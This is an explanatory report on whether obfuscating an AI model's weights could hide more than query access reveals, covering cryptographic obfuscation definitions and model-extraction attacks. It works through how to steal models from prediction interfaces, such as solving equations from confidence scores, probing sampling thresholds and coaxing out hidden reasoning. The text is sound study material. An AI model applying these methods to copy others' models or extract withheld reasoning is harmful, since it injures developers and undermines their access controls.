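# What obfuscating an AI model could hide beyond what query access already reveals

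## What it means to obfuscate a model and to query one

Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it gives the same results but a reader of the code can no longer tell how. This interests AI developers because a trained model is expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy once someone has the file. A developer who wants other people to use a model can publish the file, or keep it on its own servers and answer requests over a network. With obfuscation, the developer could instead give customers a file that they can run on their own machines but can't extract a usable model from.

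The customers can still query that file, though, and its answers reveal information about the model. How much a developer would gain from obfuscation therefore depends on how much those answers reveal.

### A model is a function

For this purpose a model is a function. An input goes in, an output comes out, and a long list of numbers, the weights, settles which output belongs to which input. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write one layer of a neural network as

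f(a) = g(A·a + B)

where a is the list of numbers arriving from the previous layer, A and B are the weights and biases that training has set, and g is a fixed non-linear function. A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A network is a stack of such layers.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the list of logits z into probabilities by dividing exp(zᵢ), for each token i, by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. The surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

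Different weights can give exactly the same function. For example, if a tiny network computes 3·ReLU(2x + 4), doubling the numbers inside the ReLU and halving the one outside gives 1.5·ReLU(4x + 8), which has the same output for every x. Jagielski and colleagues add that reordering the neurons within a layer, or inserting a dead neuron that never contributes to the output, also leaves the function unchanged. Queries alone therefore can't determine the exact weights. This does little to protect a developer, because either version of the network would be equally useful to a thief.

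### What an obfuscator keeps

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) describes an obfuscator as a kind of compiler that turns a program P into a new program O(P). O(P) must compute the same function as P and be at most polynomially larger and slower. It must also hide information about P, but definitions differ on what it must hide. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007), for example, requires less than the 2010 paper does, as the next section explains.

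No obfuscator can hide what a model's answers reveal, and this follows from the first requirement alone. Suppose an attacker can work out a secret by questioning the original model. The attacker can then follow the same procedure with the obfuscated copy. A correct copy gives the same answers as the original, so the attacker learns the same secret. This holds however good the obfuscator is, because it could hide the secret only by changing the answers.

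In this report, the query limit is everything that one can feasibly work out from query access. The word "feasibly" excludes recording a model's reply to every possible prompt, which is possible in principle but not in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. An asset lies above the query limit if no practical number of queries would reveal it.

An obfuscated copy always reveals at least as much as query access does, and may reveal more. Barak and colleagues stress that having a program differs from being able to query it, "no matter how obfuscated" the program is, because a program is a short description of the function that its holder can feed into other programs. The difference disappears when the function can be learned exactly from queries, because whoever queries it can then obtain a program too.

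They also give an example of what a developer might hope to hide. Alice has found a fast way to factor large integers, and she wants to sell Bob a program that uses it to break the RSA cryptosystem. Bob will be able to break RSA whether or not the program is obfuscated, but Alice hopes obfuscation will keep him from learning her factoring algorithm. For an AI model, the question is which of the developer's possessions users get just by running the model, like the power to break RSA, and which obfuscation might hide, like the algorithm.

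### The interface decides what an answer is

"The model's answers" can mean different things, because the same weights can sit behind different interfaces. Jagielski and colleagues rank the outputs an image classifier might return, from only the name of the most likely class, through confidence scores for the top few classes, to raw logits for all of them. They expect an attacker to do better with each step up. Language model outputs can be ranked in a similar way.

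The most revealing interface gives the user the full logits, one number per token in the vocabulary. The user could compute the output of every other interface from these. Even softmax probabilities contain slightly less information than the logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

With less access, the user receives probabilities for only a few tokens. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option to return the log probabilities of at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. The caller can also add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before the system picks one, so the input to this function is the prompt together with a set of controls. Not every model provides log probabilities. According to an error message quoted in a post in the user forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support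 removed?*, reasoning models do not support them.

Many users see only sampled text, in which the system draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. One draw reveals little about those probabilities, but a user can estimate them by repeating the prompt. If a token has a 10 per cent chance of coming first, 10,000 repetitions will estimate that chance with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. A token with a one-in-a-billion chance will probably never appear in that many repetitions. In practice, sampled text therefore reveals less than full logits, though the gap depends on how many queries the user can make.

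The most restricted of these interfaces also withholds part of the text. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers often hide those steps. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. The user gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to send back in later turns. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* likewise says that reasoning tokens are not visible through its interface. Both companies bill for the hidden tokens, so the usage figures still reveal the length of the reasoning. Providers also change how much they return from one model version to another. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary.

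A little probability shows what withholding the reasoning achieves. Write x for the prompt, r for the hidden reasoning and y for the visible answer. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

with the sum running over every piece of reasoning the model might have written. Someone who sees only answers can estimate the left-hand side as closely as patience allows. Many different combinations on the right-hand side add up to the same left-hand side, so the answers alone do not settle which reasoning produced them. The protection fails if the user can get the model to repeat its reasoning inside the answer, since r then becomes part of y. Anthropic's page warns that some of its models may refuse requests that attempt this.

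Each interface is thus a different function with its own query limit, and a developer must choose which function to obfuscate. If the developer obfuscates only the step that turns a text into logits for the next token, the holder of the copy must run the loop that produces whole answers, and so sees every token of the reasoning even if the obfuscator works correctly. To withhold the reasoning, the developer would have to obfuscate the entire loop as one program that outputs only the final answer.

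Random sampling raises a similar difficulty. Barak and colleagues treat a sampling algorithm as a program that takes a random string as part of its input. A server draws that string itself, but the holder of an obfuscated copy might supply it and could choose one that isn't random. Suppose the program picks a token by comparing a number between 0 and 1 with the running total of the probabilities. The holder could change the number in small steps, note where the output switches from one token to the next, and work out the probabilities from those points. To reveal only sampled text, the copy would have to generate its own randomness in a way the holder could not control.

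### Who can see what

Open weights give users white-box access, meaning they hold the weights and the code in usable form. They can read the numbers inside every layer, compute all the logits and retrain the model on their own data. The developer can also no longer withhold the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the gpt-oss models, whose weights are public, output their raw reasoning in a separate channel, where whoever runs the model can read it.

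Users with an obfuscated copy of a model can run it and see its inputs, its outputs and its scrambled code. They can query it as freely as any hosted model. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) makes the same observation about ordinary models on smartphones, where the phone's owner can send inputs and see predictions just as customers of an online service can. The developer can't see queries to a local copy, so it can't count or monitor them.

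Users of a hosted model see only what the interface returns and have no code to take apart, while the owner sees every request. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the owner can use this position to watch for malicious queries, disturb the outputs slightly, and limit access.

### What it means to copy a model from its answers

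Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or its function from its answers. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three aims an attacker might have, each with its own standard of success. Below, O is the original model and Ô is the extracted copy, and both are classifiers that assign a label to each input.

The attacker's easiest aim is task accuracy, which is the probability that the copy's output Ô(x) equals the correct label y for an example (x, y) drawn from the task. The attacker doesn't care whether the copy reproduces the original's mistakes.

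Fidelity is how closely the copy Ô agrees with the original model O, including on inputs where O is wrong. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and measures the probability that Ô(x) and O(x) are sufficiently similar, which for a classifier usually means that they are the same label.

Functional equivalence requires Ô(x) = O(x) for every input x, including inputs unlike any in the task. Because queries can't recover the exact weights, functional equivalence is the most that query access could achieve.

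Jagielski and Papernot illustrate the difference with points on a plane that a straight line has to sort into two classes. The original model's line puts four points on the wrong side. Say there are twenty points, so the original is 80 per cent accurate. An attacker extracts a copy whose line sorts all twenty correctly. The copy's task accuracy is 100 per cent, but its fidelity is only 80 per cent, because it disagrees with the original on the four points that the original got wrong. That disagreement also means it is not functionally equivalent to the original. If the copy's line had instead made exactly the same four mistakes but run at a slightly different angle, it would have had perfect fidelity on these points. It still would not have been functionally equivalent, because the two lines would classify some other points on the plane differently.

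These aims suit different attackers. Someone who wants to stop paying for a service needs accuracy, and would prefer a copy without the original's mistakes. Someone preparing a further attack, such as finding inputs that fool the original, needs a copy that fails where the original fails. Fidelity is harder to define for a language model, because two replies can differ in wording and be equally good, so any measure of it depends on which replies one counts as the same. Task accuracy is easier to define, as performance on the work that customers pay for.

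The most natural way to obtain such a copy is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation. Companies use authorized distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. In adversarial distillation, an outsider breaks the terms of use by training on the teacher's outputs, which are often all the outsider has access to.

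A developer considering obfuscation might want to protect the model's weights, the capability that customers pay for, the reasoning text, behaviour that rarely appears, and the ability to retrain the model for other purposes. Obfuscation can protect only those that the model's answers do not already reveal.

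## Three definitions of secure obfuscation

Cryptographers have several definitions of what an obfuscator must hide. Barak and colleagues first presented virtual black-box obfuscation in 2001. It proved too demanding, and in the full version of their paper they suggested indistinguishability obfuscation as a weaker alternative. Goldwasser and Rothblum proposed best-possible obfuscation in 2007.

The definitions treat a program as a Boolean circuit, a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes n input bits and outputs some number of bits. A neural network fits this description because a computer stores the weights as finite strings of bits and does the network's arithmetic with such gates. The size of a circuit C, written |C|, is roughly the number of gates.

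All three definitions keep the earlier requirements on the function and size of the obfuscated circuit O(C) and differ only in their security requirement. Each allows a negligible failure, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/p(n) for every polynomial p as n grows. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not.

### Virtual black-box obfuscation

Virtual black-box obfuscation compares two algorithms. The attacker A reads the obfuscated circuit and outputs one bit, which is its answer to some yes-or-no question about the original. The simulator S has to do as well as A without seeing any code, using queries alone. The obfuscator is secure if every efficient attacker A has an efficient simulator S such that, for every circuit C,

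|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1ⁿ) = 1]| ≤ neg(n)

S^C means S can query C, 1ⁿ is a string of n ones that gives S the input length, and neg(n) is a negligible function.

Under this definition, anyone who can answer a yes-or-no question about a model by studying the obfuscated copy could have answered it correctly almost as often by querying a hosted model. This guarantee is the query limit itself, and it also covers longer secrets. If an attacker could reliably extract a password from the copy, they could also tell whether its first bit is a 1, so a simulator would have to be able to work out that bit from queries.

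Barak and colleagues considered a definition that lets the attacker output more than one bit, but found it too strong. The attacker can always output the obfuscated program itself. To match that, the simulator would have to write a working program from queries alone, which it can't do if the function is hard to learn from queries.

Barak and colleagues proved that virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible for some functions, so it is best treated as an ideal upper bound on what an obfuscator could hide.

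The definition also assumes that the attacker knows nothing relevant beforehand, which makes it easier for the developer to meet. A real attacker may have read the developer's papers or have a related model to compare. Goldwasser and Rothblum mention a stricter version, by Goldwasser and Kalai, that requires security against attackers with such side information. This version cannot be met for a large class of more natural circuits.

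### Indistinguishability obfuscation

An indistinguishability obfuscator has to make equivalent programs look alike. For every efficient attacker A there must be a negligible function α such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that compute the same function and have the same size k,

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ α(k)

Suppose a developer has two versions of a model that are the same size and always give the same answers. The developer obfuscates one and hands over the result. If the obfuscation meets the definition, the recipient can't tell which version the developer started from.

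Queries don't appear in this definition, and it's hard to see from the formula what secrets it would protect. Barak and colleagues give an example of an obfuscator that satisfies it without scrambling anything. Given a circuit C, the obfuscator looks through all circuits of the same size that compute the same function and outputs the first in alphabetical order. C₁ and C₂ lead to the same output, so nobody can tell from it which one was obfuscated, but the output itself might be perfectly readable. The procedure is also far too slow to use, because the number of circuits to look through grows exponentially with their size.

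The guarantee covers only pairs of programs that compute the same function. If two models answer a single prompt differently, an indistinguishability obfuscator may leave their obfuscated copies easy to tell apart, even if no one would ever find that prompt by querying.

### Best-possible obfuscation

Goldwasser and Rothblum wanted a definition with a clearer meaning for people who have something to hide. They call the attacker a learner, L. It reads the obfuscated circuit and can output anything, not only a single bit. Their Definition 2.5 requires that for every polynomial-size learner L there is a polynomial-size simulator S such that, for all large enough n and all circuits C₁ and C₂ that compute the same function and have the same size,

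L(O(C₁)) ≈ S(C₂)

The sign ≈ means that the two outputs, which may both be random, have indistinguishable distributions. In the computational version, no efficient test can tell them apart. In the statistical version, even a test with unlimited computing time has little chance of doing so. In the perfect version, the distributions are identical.

The simulator in this definition gets a whole program, C₂, while the virtual black-box simulator gets only answers to queries. C₂ can be any program of the right size that computes the function, including the one that reveals the least. If a learner can extract something from the obfuscated copy, the simulator can extract it from C₂ too. No other program of that size would hide more, which is why the definition is called best-possible obfuscation.

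The protection is therefore relative. A best-possible obfuscation must hide a secret if at least one program of similar size for the same function hides it. If every such program exposes the secret, the obfuscation may expose it too, even if no practical number of queries would. A developer who applies best-possible obfuscation to a model knows that no other program of similar size would hide more, but not how much the obfuscation hides.

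### How the definitions fit together

For efficient obfuscators, indistinguishability obfuscation is equivalent to best-possible obfuscation, even though it seems like a much weaker guarantee. Goldwasser and Rothblum prove this in a few lines.

It is enough to consider the "empty" learner, which outputs the obfuscated circuit unchanged. If a simulator M can imitate it, so that M(C₂) ≈ O(C₁), then one can imitate any other learner L by running M on C₂ and running L on the result.

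Best-possible obfuscation implies indistinguishability. Let S be the simulator for the empty learner. By definition, O(C₁) ≈ S(C₂). The definition also applies when both circuits are C₂, so O(C₂) ≈ S(C₂). Since O(C₁) and O(C₂) are each within some small ε of S(C₂), they are within 2ε of each other.

In the other direction, suppose O is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator and L is any learner. The simulator takes C₂, obfuscates it with O, and runs L on the result. Its output is L(O(C₂)), and the real learner's output is L(O(C₁)). If some test could tell these outputs apart, running L followed by that test would tell O(C₂) from O(C₁), which contradicts the definition of an indistinguishability obfuscator.

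This last argument needs O to be efficient because the simulator has to run it. A variant of the alphabetical obfuscator that outputs the smallest circuit for the function would also satisfy the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation. A developer with an enormous budget might run it once on a model and publish the result. Customers would then have the smallest circuit that computes the model, which they may have had no feasible way to find from an ordinary copy of the weights. A smaller network that does the same job is cheaper to run, so the obfuscated copy could be more useful to a thief than the original.

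Goldwasser and Rothblum point out that slow obfuscators could still be useful, because an owner might be willing to spend a huge amount of time obfuscating a small core of a program. But they knew of no way to build even an inefficient best-possible obfuscator for general circuits. Part of the difficulty is that under the perfect version of the definition, the simulator always runs fast and produces exactly what the obfuscator would have produced, so one could use the simulator in place of the slow obfuscator.

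It remains to show that an efficient virtual black-box obfuscator is also a best-possible one. Take two equivalent circuits of the same size and any efficient test D that outputs one bit. D counts as a virtual black-box attacker, so it has a simulator that works from queries alone. C₁ and C₂ give the same answer to every query, so the simulator outputs 1 with the same probability q for both. Then

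|Pr[D(O(C₁)) = 1] − q| ≤ neg(n) and |Pr[D(O(C₂)) = 1] − q| ≤ neg(n)

and the two probabilities for D differ by at most 2·neg(n). No efficient test can tell the obfuscations apart, which makes O an indistinguishability obfuscator, and an efficient one is best-possible.

There is a loose end about size. Definition 2.5 compares O(C₁) only with programs as large as C₁, and a program that hides more might need more room. Barak and colleagues deal with this by padding C with useless gates before obfuscating it. Let O′ be any rival obfuscator, and pad C until it is as large as O′(C). The padded circuit and O′(C) now have the same size and compute the same function, so an indistinguishability obfuscator O makes them look alike:

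O(Pad(C)) ≈ O(O′(C))

Anyone who holds O′(C) can compute the right-hand side by running O. So whatever the left-hand side reveals, O′(C) reveals too.

If some method, perhaps one that nobody has discovered, could obfuscate a particular AI model so that it revealed no more than query access does, an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator could do the same, given enough padding. The developer wouldn't need to know the other method. If no method could do it, padding wouldn't help.

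### A password that a best-possible obfuscator gives away

The implication from virtual black-box to best-possible obfuscation doesn't run backwards, at least when the obfuscated program has to stay in a restricted format. Goldwasser and Rothblum show this with point functions. A point function has a secret string p of n bits and gives

I_p(x) = 1 if x = p, and 0 otherwise.

A password check, for example, accepts only one n-bit string p. If p was chosen at random, queries reveal almost nothing about it, because each wrong guess eliminates only one string. The chance of finding p within q different guesses is q/2ⁿ. With 128 bits, a trillion guesses have about a 3 × 10⁻²⁷ chance of success.

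Now suppose the program has to be an ordered binary decision diagram, which is a kind of flowchart. Each node tests one bit of the input and has an exit for 0 and an exit for 1. Every path reads the bits in the same order, reads no bit twice, and ends at a box that contains the output.

If the password p is 101, the largest sensible diagram tests the first bit, then the second, then the third along every path, which takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 nodes. Only the path 1, 0, 1 ends in an output of 1. Working from the bottom, we can delete any node whose two exits lead to the same place (and, in general, merge nodes that do the same job). If the input starts with 00, 01 or 11, the third bit doesn't affect the output, so we can delete the three nodes that test it there. If the first bit is 0, the second bit doesn't affect the output either, so we can delete that node too. The remaining three nodes form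 a chain that outputs 1 only along the exits 1, 0 and 1, so anyone can read the password off the diagram.

The tidied diagram is a canonical form, meaning that all programs that compute the same function yield the same diagram. Bryant, who introduced these diagrams, showed that every function has a unique smallest one and that it can be found efficiently if the starting diagram is of polynomial size.

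A canonical form gives a best-possible obfuscator, which converts the diagram to that form and outputs the result. The simulator starts from another diagram for the same function, converts it in the same way, and produces exactly the same output. This meets the perfect version of the definition and holds even against learners with unlimited computing time, but the output still displays the password.

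No obfuscator that has to output a decision diagram can hide p, because the recipient can always simplify the diagram and read p from it. A simulator with only query access can't reliably find even one bit of p, so virtual black-box obfuscation of point functions is impossible in this format.

Goldwasser and Rothblum call this separation weak because it depends on the format, and programs in other formats can hide p. In a construction by Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai, everyone can call a shared random function R, and the obfuscated program stores only the value R(p). Given an input x, it computes R(x) and outputs 1 if the values match. The holder sees R(p) but can use it only to check guesses of p. Canetti and Wee found ways to hide p without a shared random function, relying on problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

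So whether a secret stays hidden can depend on what kind of program the obfuscator is allowed to output. A developer might want an obfuscated model to remain an ordinary neural network so that it runs quickly on existing chips. That requirement also restricts the format, and it could expose secrets that a less conventional program would have hidden.

### Reordered and rescaled neurons

A very small neural network shows what best-possible obfuscation would and would not do for weights. Network A has one input and two hidden neurons:

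A(x) = 3·ReLU(2x + 4) + 1·ReLU(x − 1)

Network B has the neurons in the opposite order, with different numbers:

B(x) = 0.5·ReLU(2x − 2) + 6·ReLU(x + 2)

The two networks compute the same function, because B only reorders and rescales A's neurons. At x = 3, for instance, A gives 3·10 + 2 = 32 and B gives 0.5·4 + 6·5 = 32.

Best-possible obfuscation hides which of two equivalent programs, A or B, the developer had. This could matter for watermarking. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits, so a developer might store a hidden watermark in the order of the neurons to recognise stolen copies. Barak and colleagues prove that obfuscation would erase any watermark that leaves the program's function exactly unchanged. The extraction procedure must not find the mark in an obfuscated unmarked program, or it would report marks in programs that have none. An indistinguishability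 obfuscator makes the marked program look the same as the unmarked one, so the procedure can't find the mark there either. They suggest that a watermark could survive if it changed the program's output on some secret input.

Goldwasser and Rothblum say one purpose of obfuscation is to remove information that doesn't affect a program's output, such as embarrassing comments in the code. In a model, the equivalent would be any trace of how the developer built the network that shows in the arrangement of the weights but doesn't affect the model's answers.

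The obfuscation may still leak usable weights. Rescale every neuron so that the number multiplying x inside the ReLU is 1, and sort the neurons by where they switch on. Both networks turn into

6·ReLU(x + 2) + 1·ReLU(x − 1)

This is a canonical form for networks with two hidden neurons, provided that the numbers multiplying x are positive, the outer weights aren't zero and the neurons switch on at different points. The function is flat up to x = −2, has slope 6 from there to x = 1, and has slope 7 after that. The positions of the two bends and the change of slope at each depend only on the function, so every network of this kind that computes it has the same canonical form.

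By the argument used for decision diagrams, rescaling and sorting is therefore a perfect best-possible obfuscator for these little networks. The person who receives the output has a set of weights just as good as the developer's. They could retrain it or build on it exactly as they could with A. (In a network this small, queries would find the bends as well. The leak matters when a function is too complicated for that.)

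The example doesn't carry over directly to a frontier model. Large networks can be equivalent in many other ways, and an efficient canonical form for general circuits would imply P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. An obfuscator for general circuits can also output programs that look nothing like a network. Best-possible obfuscation would then hide the weights if any program of similar size does, but one cannot tell from the definition whether such a program exists.

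The networks' outputs also have to match exactly. Computers round their results, so adding numbers in a different order can change the last digit. If reordering the neurons of a real model changes even one output, the two versions compute different functions and the guarantee doesn't cover them. The developer could avoid this by using arithmetic whose results don't depend on the order of addition.

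### Limits on what any obfuscator can achieve

Ideally, an obfuscated model would stay secure however much computing power an attacker had. Goldwasser and Rothblum give strong evidence that this is impossible for general programs, and even for the very simple class of 3-CNF formulas. A 3-CNF formula is a list of conditions that must all hold, each of which offers up to three alternatives, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". They prove that if statistically secure best-possible obfuscation were possible for these formulas, even with a slow obfuscator, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is an infinite sequence of classes of problems, beginning with P and NP, and most complexity theorists expect each class to be larger than the one before.

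The proof is easiest to follow for perfect security. A formula is unsatisfiable if no assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. No known method gives a short proof of this for every unsatisfiable formula. Let φ be the formula in question, and let ψ be an obviously unsatisfiable formula of the same size. Let S be the simulator for the empty learner.

- If φ is unsatisfiable, then φ and ψ compute the same function, which always outputs 0. Perfect security makes the outputs of S(φ) and S(ψ) identically distributed, so there are random strings r and r′ for which S(φ; r) = S(ψ; r′).
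- If φ is satisfiable, the two formulas compute different functions. The obfuscations have to preserve those functions, so S(φ) and S(ψ) can never produce the same circuit.

The pair (r, r′) would thus be a short proof that φ is unsatisfiable, and anyone could check it by running S twice. The full argument, for statistical security, allows a distance of up to 1/10 between the obfuscator's output and the simulator's. The simulator's outputs for two formulas are then less than 1/3 apart if the formulas are equivalent and more than 2/3 apart if they aren't. This gap puts equivalence checking in a complexity class that is not believed to contain it. The same conclusion holds for efficient, statistically secure indistinguishability obfuscation.

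An unconditional proof of impossibility is too much to hope for. If P equalled NP, one could efficiently find the smallest circuit for any function, and outputting that circuit would be perfect best-possible obfuscation for every circuit of polynomial size. But if the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, a general-purpose obfuscator has to rely on some problem being hard to compute. If someone later found an efficient way to solve that problem, a developer couldn't recall the obfuscated copies of a model already handed out.

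Letting the obfuscated model make occasional mistakes, which many customers would tolerate, would not help either. Goldwasser and Rothblum find that their negative results still apply if the obfuscated program has a small constant chance of error on each input.

Their other impossibility result concerns programs that can call a shared random function R, a random oracle. Each program in their example is a point function with a secret p and a random string r, the pad. The program stores r in plain view, but instead of p it stores only y = R(p∘r), where ∘ joins two strings. On input x, it outputs 1 if R(x∘r) = y. Changing the pad doesn't change what the program computes, so a best-possible obfuscator would have to hide the pad.

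No efficient obfuscator can hide the pad r. Neither the obfuscator nor the program it produces has access to p, so the program can check whether x equals p only by calling R on x∘r. Anyone who can watch the calls to R can test a guess s at the pad by running the program on a random x and checking whether it calls R on x∘s. It almost always does if the guess is right and almost never does if the guess is wrong. Two programs that compute the same function with different pads are therefore easy to tell apart.

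The proof assumes that calls to R are visible from outside, and it leaves open whether ordinary circuits can be obfuscated. Goldwasser and Rothblum take the result as a sign that obfuscating them would require a way to hide complicated internal computations, which in 2007 seemed a long way off. Cryptographers have since proposed candidate constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation. Visible calls could still be a problem for an obfuscated AI model that relied on an outside service such as a search engine, because whoever ran the model could read its requests.

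## Functions that can be learned from queries

Virtual black-box obfuscation is impossible for some functions, but it is easy and needs no cryptography for functions that anyone can learn exactly by querying them.

### Publishing what a learner finds

A learner L is an algorithm that queries a function C and then outputs a program, written L^C. A class of functions is exactly learnable from queries if a single efficient L outputs, for every C in the class, a program that agrees with C on every input. A learner that makes random choices may fail with negligible probability.

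The definition refers to a class of functions because L could have any single function built in, leaving it nothing to learn. *Obfuscation for Cryptographic Purposes* (Hofheinz, Malone-Lee and Stam, 2009) makes the same point about obfuscation, which has no purpose if everyone already knows which function the program computes. For an AI model, the class might be all networks with a certain published architecture, and the secret would be which of them the developer has.

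A lock that reads a long string of bits but compares only the first ten with a secret has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible secrets. A learner can try them all and write a program that contains the right one. *On Obfuscating Point Functions* (Wee, 2005) gives short prefixes like this as an example of a learnable class. A lock that checks 128 bits is not learnable.

Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai observed that every exactly learnable class has a trivial obfuscator. The developer runs the learning algorithm L, answers its queries by running the original program C, and publishes the output, L^C, instead of C. The published program computes the same function as C, and its size is at most polynomial because L produces it in polynomial time.

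To prove that this is secure, take any attacker A who reads the published program. The simulator S has only query access to C, but L needs nothing more. So S runs L, obtains L^C, and runs A on it. Then

Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] = Pr[A(L^C) = 1] = Pr[S^C(1ⁿ) = 1]

and the difference that the virtual black-box definition limits to a negligible amount is exactly zero. The argument doesn't depend on A's output being a single bit, or on any problem being hard to compute.

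The published program for the ten-bit lock shows the secret openly, but it is still a perfect virtual black-box obfuscation because someone with only query access could also find the secret within the query limit.

Wee also proved a converse for the stronger definition mentioned earlier, under which the simulator must write a whole program from queries alone. Every efficient test must have at most a small chance of telling the simulator's program from a real obfuscation. One such test runs the program on a fixed input y and checks the answer. A real obfuscation answers correctly, so if the test has at most a 1/4 chance of telling the two apart, the simulator's program must answer correctly at y with probability at least about 3/4.

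This holds for every y, but each fake may be wrong somewhere. The learner therefore makes n² fakes and combines them into one program that takes a majority vote. By a standard bound, the vote goes wrong at a given input with probability of roughly e^(−n²/8) at most. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the chance of a mistake anywhere is at most about

2ⁿ · e^(−n²/8)

For n = 128, the vote involves 16,384 programs and the bound is about 10⁻⁸⁵¹. The simulator is thus an exact learner, so an obfuscator can meet this stronger definition only for classes where queries already reveal a working program.

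Under the usual one-bit definition, exact learnability is sufficient but not necessary. Password checks, for example, aren't exactly learnable, yet some constructions obfuscate them.

### What the developer's own file may add

The theorem makes it safe to publish L^C, but not C itself. The developer's weights are only one of many sets that compute the same function. Which set training produces can depend on the random initial weights and the order of the training data, so the final weights may carry traces of both. L^C can't contain those traces, because the learner gets information about C only from C's outputs. Publishing the original weights would reveal any such traces, even if the function is easy to learn.

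An efficient indistinguishability obfuscator O can hide the traces even if the developer doesn't know L. This follows from the earlier padding argument, with L as the rival obfuscator. Pad both C and L^C to a size k at least as large as C and as any program that L might output. Then

O(Pad(C)) ≈ O(Pad(L^C))

Anyone with query access can produce the right-hand side by running the learner L, padding its output and applying the obfuscator O. The simulator for an attacker A does this and then runs A on the result. The simulator's success probability differs from A's by at most α(k) + δ, where α(k) is the obfuscator's negligible error and δ is the probability that the learner fails. Indistinguishability obfuscation therefore meets the virtual black-box standard on exactly learnable classes.

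The padding matters because a learner's program, like the majority vote among 16,384 programs, can be much larger than C. A developer who doesn't know the learner has to guess how much padding is enough.

### Three questions for three unknowns

Linear models are the simplest example of an exactly learnable class in machine learning. A linear model with d inputs computes

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d

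and has d + 1 unknown parameters. Each answer gives one linear equation in those unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen questions determine them all. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, introduced this equation-solving attack against commercial prediction services.

With d = 2, an attacker can ask about three points:

- f(0, 0) = 0.5, so a₀ = 0.5.
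- f(1, 0) = 2.5, so a₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.
- f(0, 1) = −1, so a₂ = −1 − 0.5 = −1.5.

The model is f(x) = 0.5 + 2x₁ − 1.5x₂, and the attacker can now compute its output on any input. The three queried points must not lie on one line. For example, querying (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would reveal a₀ and the sum a₁ + a₂, but not a₁ or a₂ individually.

A logistic model uses the same linear expression to classify inputs. It turns f(x) into a probability,

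p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x)))

and predicts "yes" if p is above one half. If the service returns p as a confidence value, the attacker can undo the last step, because f(x) = ln(p / (1 − p)). For the model above, the three answers, rounded to four decimal places, would be 0.6225, 0.9241 and 0.2689. Converting them back gives a₀ ≈ 0.5002, a₁ ≈ 1.9992 and a₂ ≈ −1.5004. The small errors come from the rounding, and more digits in the answers would reduce them.

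Extracting models from real services took more queries than this, but still not many. Tramèr and colleagues extracted two logistic regression models from Amazon's service. The first, which recognised digits, took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the second, trained on a data set called Adult, took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. The researchers describe the copies as 100 per cent equivalent to the originals.

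Their attack on decision trees had to work differently because a tree has no equation to solve. A decision tree runs the input through a series of tests and returns the answer stored at the leaf where the path ends. The attackers used the confidence value to identify the leaf. When a small change to the input changed the confidence value, they knew the input had taken another path. On the BigML service, this attack recovered one tree with 1,150 queries and another with 4,013.

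One defence is to return only "yes" or "no". This slows the attack, because three 32-bit parameters contain 96 bits of information in total and each answer supplies at most one. It also hides the scale of the parameters, because doubling a₀, a₁ and a₂ changes the confidence values but not the predictions. An attacker can still recover the line that separates "yes" from "no". Tramèr and colleagues found that potentially harmful extraction was still possible without confidence values.

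### Borrowing from active learning

Machine learning researchers studied active learning before anyone used it to steal models. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled, usually to save on labelling costs. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) points out that a model extraction attacker also chooses examples, but uses the target model to label them.

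Model extraction most closely matches query synthesis, a version of active learning in which the learner can invent any input. Other versions let the learner choose only among examples drawn from real data, which an attacker may not have. Chandrasekaran and colleagues define an ε-extraction attack as one that produces a copy with error of at most ε, by some chosen measure, within a fixed number of queries and with a stated probability of success. An attacker can use any query synthesis algorithm as such an attack by sending its queries to the model, and the number of queries and the probability of success stay the same.

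An attacker who chooses which inputs to query may need far fewer examples than one who learns from random inputs. Suppose a model outputs "no" for every number between 0 and 1 below some threshold and "yes" for every number above it. The attacker can query the midpoint, discard the half that doesn't contain the threshold, and repeat with the remaining half. Twenty queries locate the threshold to within one part in a million. Reaching the same accuracy from random examples would take on the order of a million of them.

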